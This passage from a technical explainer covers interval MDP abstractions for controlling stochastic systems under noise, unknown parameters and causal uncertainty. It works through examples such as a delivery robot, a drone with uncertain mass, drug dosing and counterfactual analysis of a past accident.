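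The goal and the forbidden area must consist of whole regions. For example, finitely many polygons can't fill a circular goal exactly, so a cautious modeller counts only the regions entirely inside it. The upper bound also applies only to controllers that follow this policy. A controller that reacts to the exact position may do better. If the robot on the approach drives 1.5 − x metres, it aims at the middle of the bay from every x and stops in the bay with probability 0.988, so the interval shrinks to a single number.

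### Noise and unknown parameters in one interval

*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) defines each action by a target instead of a fixed control input. An action is available in a region only if the controller could reach the target from every position there with no noise and all parameters at their nominal values. The method applies to linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control input, plus noise.

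It covers both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric part is noise, which the modeller can sample but whose distribution is unknown. The epistemic part comes from fixed parameters, such as a drone's mass, for which the modeller has only bounds. Suppose the delivery robot's load makes it drive anywhere from 90 to 110 percent of the commanded distance. Each command is for at most 1.5 metres, so the robot may miss its target by up to 0.15 metres even without noise. For a 1.5-metre command, a noise value w can lead to any position from 1.35 + w to 1.65 + w.

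The probability that this entire range lies in the bay is a lower bound on the probability of stopping there, and the probability that at least part of it does is an upper bound. With the Gaussian noise above, the interval is [0.920, 0.999]. When the noise distribution is unknown, the method draws N samples and counts how many ranges lie entirely inside the bay (R) and how many at least touch it (R̃). The upper bound is

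R̃/N + √( ln(1/β) / (2N) ),

and the lower bound is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for R successes in N trials with error probability β/N. Each interval is correct with probability at least 1 − 2β. For L regions and M actions, the stated confidence that the final guarantee holds is 1 − 2βLM.

The factor LM relies on an action having the same intervals in every region where it is available. With unknown parameters, the possible error depends on the starting region, so there may be up to L²M different intervals. With 480 regions, 480 actions, 20,000 samples and a total error probability of 0.01, replacing LM with L²M increases the margin on each upper bound only slightly, from 0.021 to 0.024.

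In the main experiment, a drone with a mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg had to reach a target position within 12 steps without exceeding a speed limit. Badings and colleagues set the noise almost to zero to isolate the effect of the unknown mass. The model had 480 regions, and the whole computation took about three seconds. In simulations, the drone's success probability was at least as high as guaranteed for every initial state, even when the mass was well outside the assumed range. When they built the model for a mass of exactly 1 kg instead, the guarantee was false for 6 percent of initial states if the drone's actual mass was at the edge of that range.

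They also tested automated delivery of an anaesthetic, using a simplified model with 8,000 regions. Three patient-specific parameters were uncertain by 10 percent. The controller had to keep the drug concentration within safe limits for 20 steps of 20 seconds. The method found suitable controllers for most starting concentrations, but not when the concentration in one of the three modelled body compartments was already high.

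### Finer regions and larger models

A third test was to keep the five rooms of a building within 2.5 °C of 21 °C for five hours. The state consists of ten temperatures, one for each room and each radiator, which is too many to divide into a grid. Badings and colleagues therefore modelled each room separately and treated the influence of its neighbours as an unknown disturbance. The disturbance is bounded because two rooms within the permitted range differ by at most 5 °C. Without this step, even two rooms on the coarsest grid exceeded the computer's memory. For one room with uncertain radiator output, the model grew as follows:

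| Grid | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 25 | 378 | 100,994 | 6 s |
| 25 × 35 | 878 | 463,173 | 11 s |
| 35 × 45 | 1,578 | 2.9 million | 30 s |
| 50 × 70 | 3,505 | 9.5 million | 80 s |
| 70 × 100 | 7,003 | 81.8 million | 475 s |

Finer grids gave better guarantees, but the finest had 19 times as many states as the coarsest and about 810 times as many transitions. Transitions grew faster because smaller regions make more actions available and the same noise spreads each action's result over more regions. The number of dimensions matters even more. Halving the width of the regions in every direction multiplies their number by 4 for one room and by 1,024 for all ten temperatures together.

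*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of transitions by storing separate intervals for each coordinate. If four coordinates are each divided into 20 parts, an action can lead to up to 160,000 regions but needs only 80 intervals. The method requires the noise to be independent across coordinates. On five simulated systems, it guaranteed probabilities up to 25 percentage points higher than an ordinary interval abstraction built from the same data, and it used up to 23 times less memory. Part of the improvement comes from dividing the error budget among fewer intervals. The planner still needs a value for each of the 160,000 states in the example.

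### Leaving the controller some freedom

A robust policy usually specifies one control input per region, even if others would be equally safe and use less energy. In their April 2026 paper, Riccardi and colleagues let each action stand for a small set of inputs. The interval bounds are the minimum and maximum transition probabilities over all positions in the region and all inputs in the set, so the guarantee holds whichever of these inputs the controller uses. At every step, a second program predicts the system's behavior over the next few steps and selects the input with the lowest expected cost. It may use a simplified model of the system, because an error in that model can raise the cost but can't invalidate the guarantee.

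They tested this on an underpowered car climbing a hill, a steered car avoiding obstacles and a simple moving mass. The costs are averages over 100 simulated runs:

| Task | Size of input sets | Guaranteed success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | Single input | 0.991 | 192.8 |
| Hill climbing | Small | 0.987 | 91.0 |
| Hill climbing | Large | 0.744 | 92.4 |
| Steered car | Single input | 0.997 | 1,771 |
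| Steered car | Medium | 0.992 | 1,730 |
| Steered car | Large | 0.121 | 1,909 |
| Moving mass | Single input | 0.999 | 141.2 |
| Moving mass | Large | 0.898 | 126.6 |

In the hill-climbing task, lowering the guaranteed probability of success by 0.004 more than halved the cost. The gain for the steered car was only 2 percent. As the sets grow, the guarantee falls slowly at first and then may collapse, so the modeller has to try several sizes. For the hill-climbing task, with a model of 50,400 regions, choosing an input took about seven seconds per step. The experiments assume that the dynamics and noise distribution are known, although sampling could supply the bounds instead.

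### Learning an abstraction from a simulator

*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2022) treats uncertainty about the noise distribution separately from the effect of merging positions. It computes intervals for that effect under one nominal noise distribution, then allows the true distribution to be anywhere within a given Wasserstein distance of the nominal one. This can cover noise that changes after the data were collected, but the inner problem becomes a linear program.

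*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that needs a Lipschitz constant and a simulator that can start from any chosen state, but not the dynamics or the noise distribution. The Lipschitz constant is a number K such that, under the same noise and input, two starting points a distance d apart lead to next states at most Kd apart. One simulated move therefore limits where every other starting point in the region can lead under that noise and input. The tool counts such moves and computes Clopper-Pearson intervals from the counts.

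For the robot that always drives 0.8 metres, K is 1. A simulated move from the middle of the approach ends at 1.3 + w. Other starting points are up to 0.5 metres away, so their next positions could be anywhere from 0.8 + w to 1.8 + w. This range is as long as the bay and fits inside it only if w is exactly 0.2, which has probability zero. The lower bound for the bay is therefore 0 however many moves the modeller simulates, although the exact bound is 0.159. If the modeller splits the approach in half, the ranges are half as long, and the lower bound from the second half can approach 0.77 with enough simulated moves.

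Bahmani and colleagues point out that such Lipschitz ranges can also include transitions that never occurred in the data, which produces intervals starting at zero. The model may then lose the stability that their method for temporal-logic requirements needs.

DARSY can reduce the loss by adding bounds on blocks of neighbouring regions. If the modeller also splits the bay in half, the ranges from the second half of the approach are as long as each half of the bay, so the lower bound for each half is zero. An ordinary interval MDP would then lose the information that the robot usually lands in one of the halves, but a bound on the two together keeps the 0.77.

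### What would have happened under another action

After an accident, people often ask whether a different action would have prevented it. Suppose the robot can take a west or an east route, which lead to different places. Over many days, the west route succeeds 50 percent of the time and the east route 70 percent. Today the robot took the west route and failed. Would it have succeeded on the east route?

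Suppose the west route fails on 50 of 100 typical days and the east route fails on 30. If the west route failed today, the probability that the east route would have succeeded may differ from 0.7, because the same conditions may affect both routes. If all 30 east failures happen on days when the west route also fails, the east route would have succeeded on 20 of those 50 days, so the probability is 0.4. If they all happen on the other days, the probability is 1. The robot can take only one route at a time, so its trip records can't be used to work out how often both routes fail on the same day, and even unlimited data can't narrow the interval [0.4, 1].

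In general, let q be the probability of what actually happened and p the ordinary probability of the result in question under the other action. If the two actions have no possible next state in common, the counterfactual probability lies between

max( 0, (p + q − 1)/q ) and min( 1, p/q ).

These bounds are often useless for rare events. If the west route failed on only 20 percent of days, the interval would be [0, 1].

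A structural causal model would answer the question. It contains an unobserved variable, here the day's conditions, that determines the result of every action in every state. But many causal models fit the same MDP. With four states and two actions, there are 65,536 ways to assign a next state to every state-action pair, and the MDP determines only some sums of these assignments' probabilities. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) derived formulas that bound the answer over all causal models that meet two conditions.

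These conditions matter when the actions share possible next states. Under counterfactual stability, the result changes from the observed one to another only if the new action makes the other result relatively more likely. Under counterfactual monotonicity, observing a result can't make it less likely under a different action, and a result that could have occurred but didn't can't become more likely. If both routes lead to the same goal or the same dead end, the conditions narrow the interval from [0.4, 1] to [0.4, 0.7].

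Without conditions such as monotonicity, the bounds would often be too wide to use, but data on single trips can't confirm these conditions, and they can be wrong. Suppose the robot could take either the tiled hall, which is slippery when wet, or the dusty ramp, which is safer when wet. A slip in the hall suggests that the floor was wet, so the ramp would have been more likely than usual to work, a possibility that monotonicity rules out.

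### Causal and statistical bounds together

The formulas above assume exact transition probabilities. In October 2026, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* extended them to interval MDPs. In the example with separate destinations, suppose the data show only that the west route fails with probability between 0.45 and 0.55 and that the east route succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.75. The lower bound on the counterfactual probability then falls from 0.40 to (0.65 + 0.45 − 1)/0.45, or about 0.22, and the upper bound is still 1.

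Applying the formulas to every step of an observed path gives a counterfactual interval MDP, whose bounds differ from step to step. If the original intervals contain the true MDP with probability at least 1 − α, the counterfactual intervals contain the true counterfactual MDP with at least the same probability. By including the number of changes still allowed in each state, robust value iteration can then find the fewest action changes that would have guaranteed a given average reward. The result is conservative because the intervals may combine probabilities from different causal models.

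One experiment used a grid world to estimate how well a good policy would have done on paths recorded under a worse one. The policy's true value was 333. These are the average lower and upper bounds over 100 observed paths:

| Paths used to learn the model | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
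| Exact model | 249 | 387 | 138 |

A hundred times as much data removed most of the statistical uncertainty, but the width of 138 comes from not knowing the causal model and would remain even with unlimited data.

Many earlier studies chose one causal model in advance, usually the Gumbel-max model. Policies based on it did worse when the researchers evaluated them against all causal models that met the researchers' conditions. On a frozen-lake task, the average worst-case value was −4.8, compared with 34.6 for the new method and 34.7 when the transition probabilities were known exactly. The Gumbel-max method also tended to underestimate how many actions had to change. In one grid-world accident, according to the new method, changing one action would have kept most paths out of a fire, but more than 60 percent of paths would have reached the goal only with two changes.

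The closed formulas keep the computation manageable. In an aircraft-avoidance task, building the counterfactual model took 10 seconds, compared with 293 seconds for the Gumbel-max version. Some lower bounds are looser than necessary, but computing the exact ones changed at most 4.4 percent of transitions and had little effect on the policies.

### Sample more, refine or accept

To see whether more samples would help, a modeller can recompute an interval without its statistical margin. For the robot with an uncertain load, the counts would approach R/N = 0.920 and R̃/N = 0.999, so a width of 0.079 would remain after unlimited sampling. More samples are worthwhile if the margins add much more than that. If they add little, the modeller has to find the source of the remaining width.

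When the interval's width comes from merging different positions, the remedy is to refine the partition, at least in the regions that affect the robust value most. Refinement can also widen the statistical margins. If a fixed log has to cover all regions, halving each region's side lengths in two dimensions leaves it a quarter of the data and roughly doubles those margins. When the interval's width comes from a physical parameter, measuring that parameter may take less effort than either remedy. For example, weighing the robot's load would narrow the interval in a way that more noise samples can't.

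Reducing causal uncertainty requires different evidence. If the robot recorded how wet the floor was on every trip, the modeller could make wetness part of the state and learn which failures tend to occur together. Nobody can add this measurement to an old log, so for a past accident the planner may have to accept the interval. It is also sensible to accept the interval when the robust value already meets the requirement. If the loading bay needs a success rate of 80 percent, for example, the model with the approach split in half is good enough.
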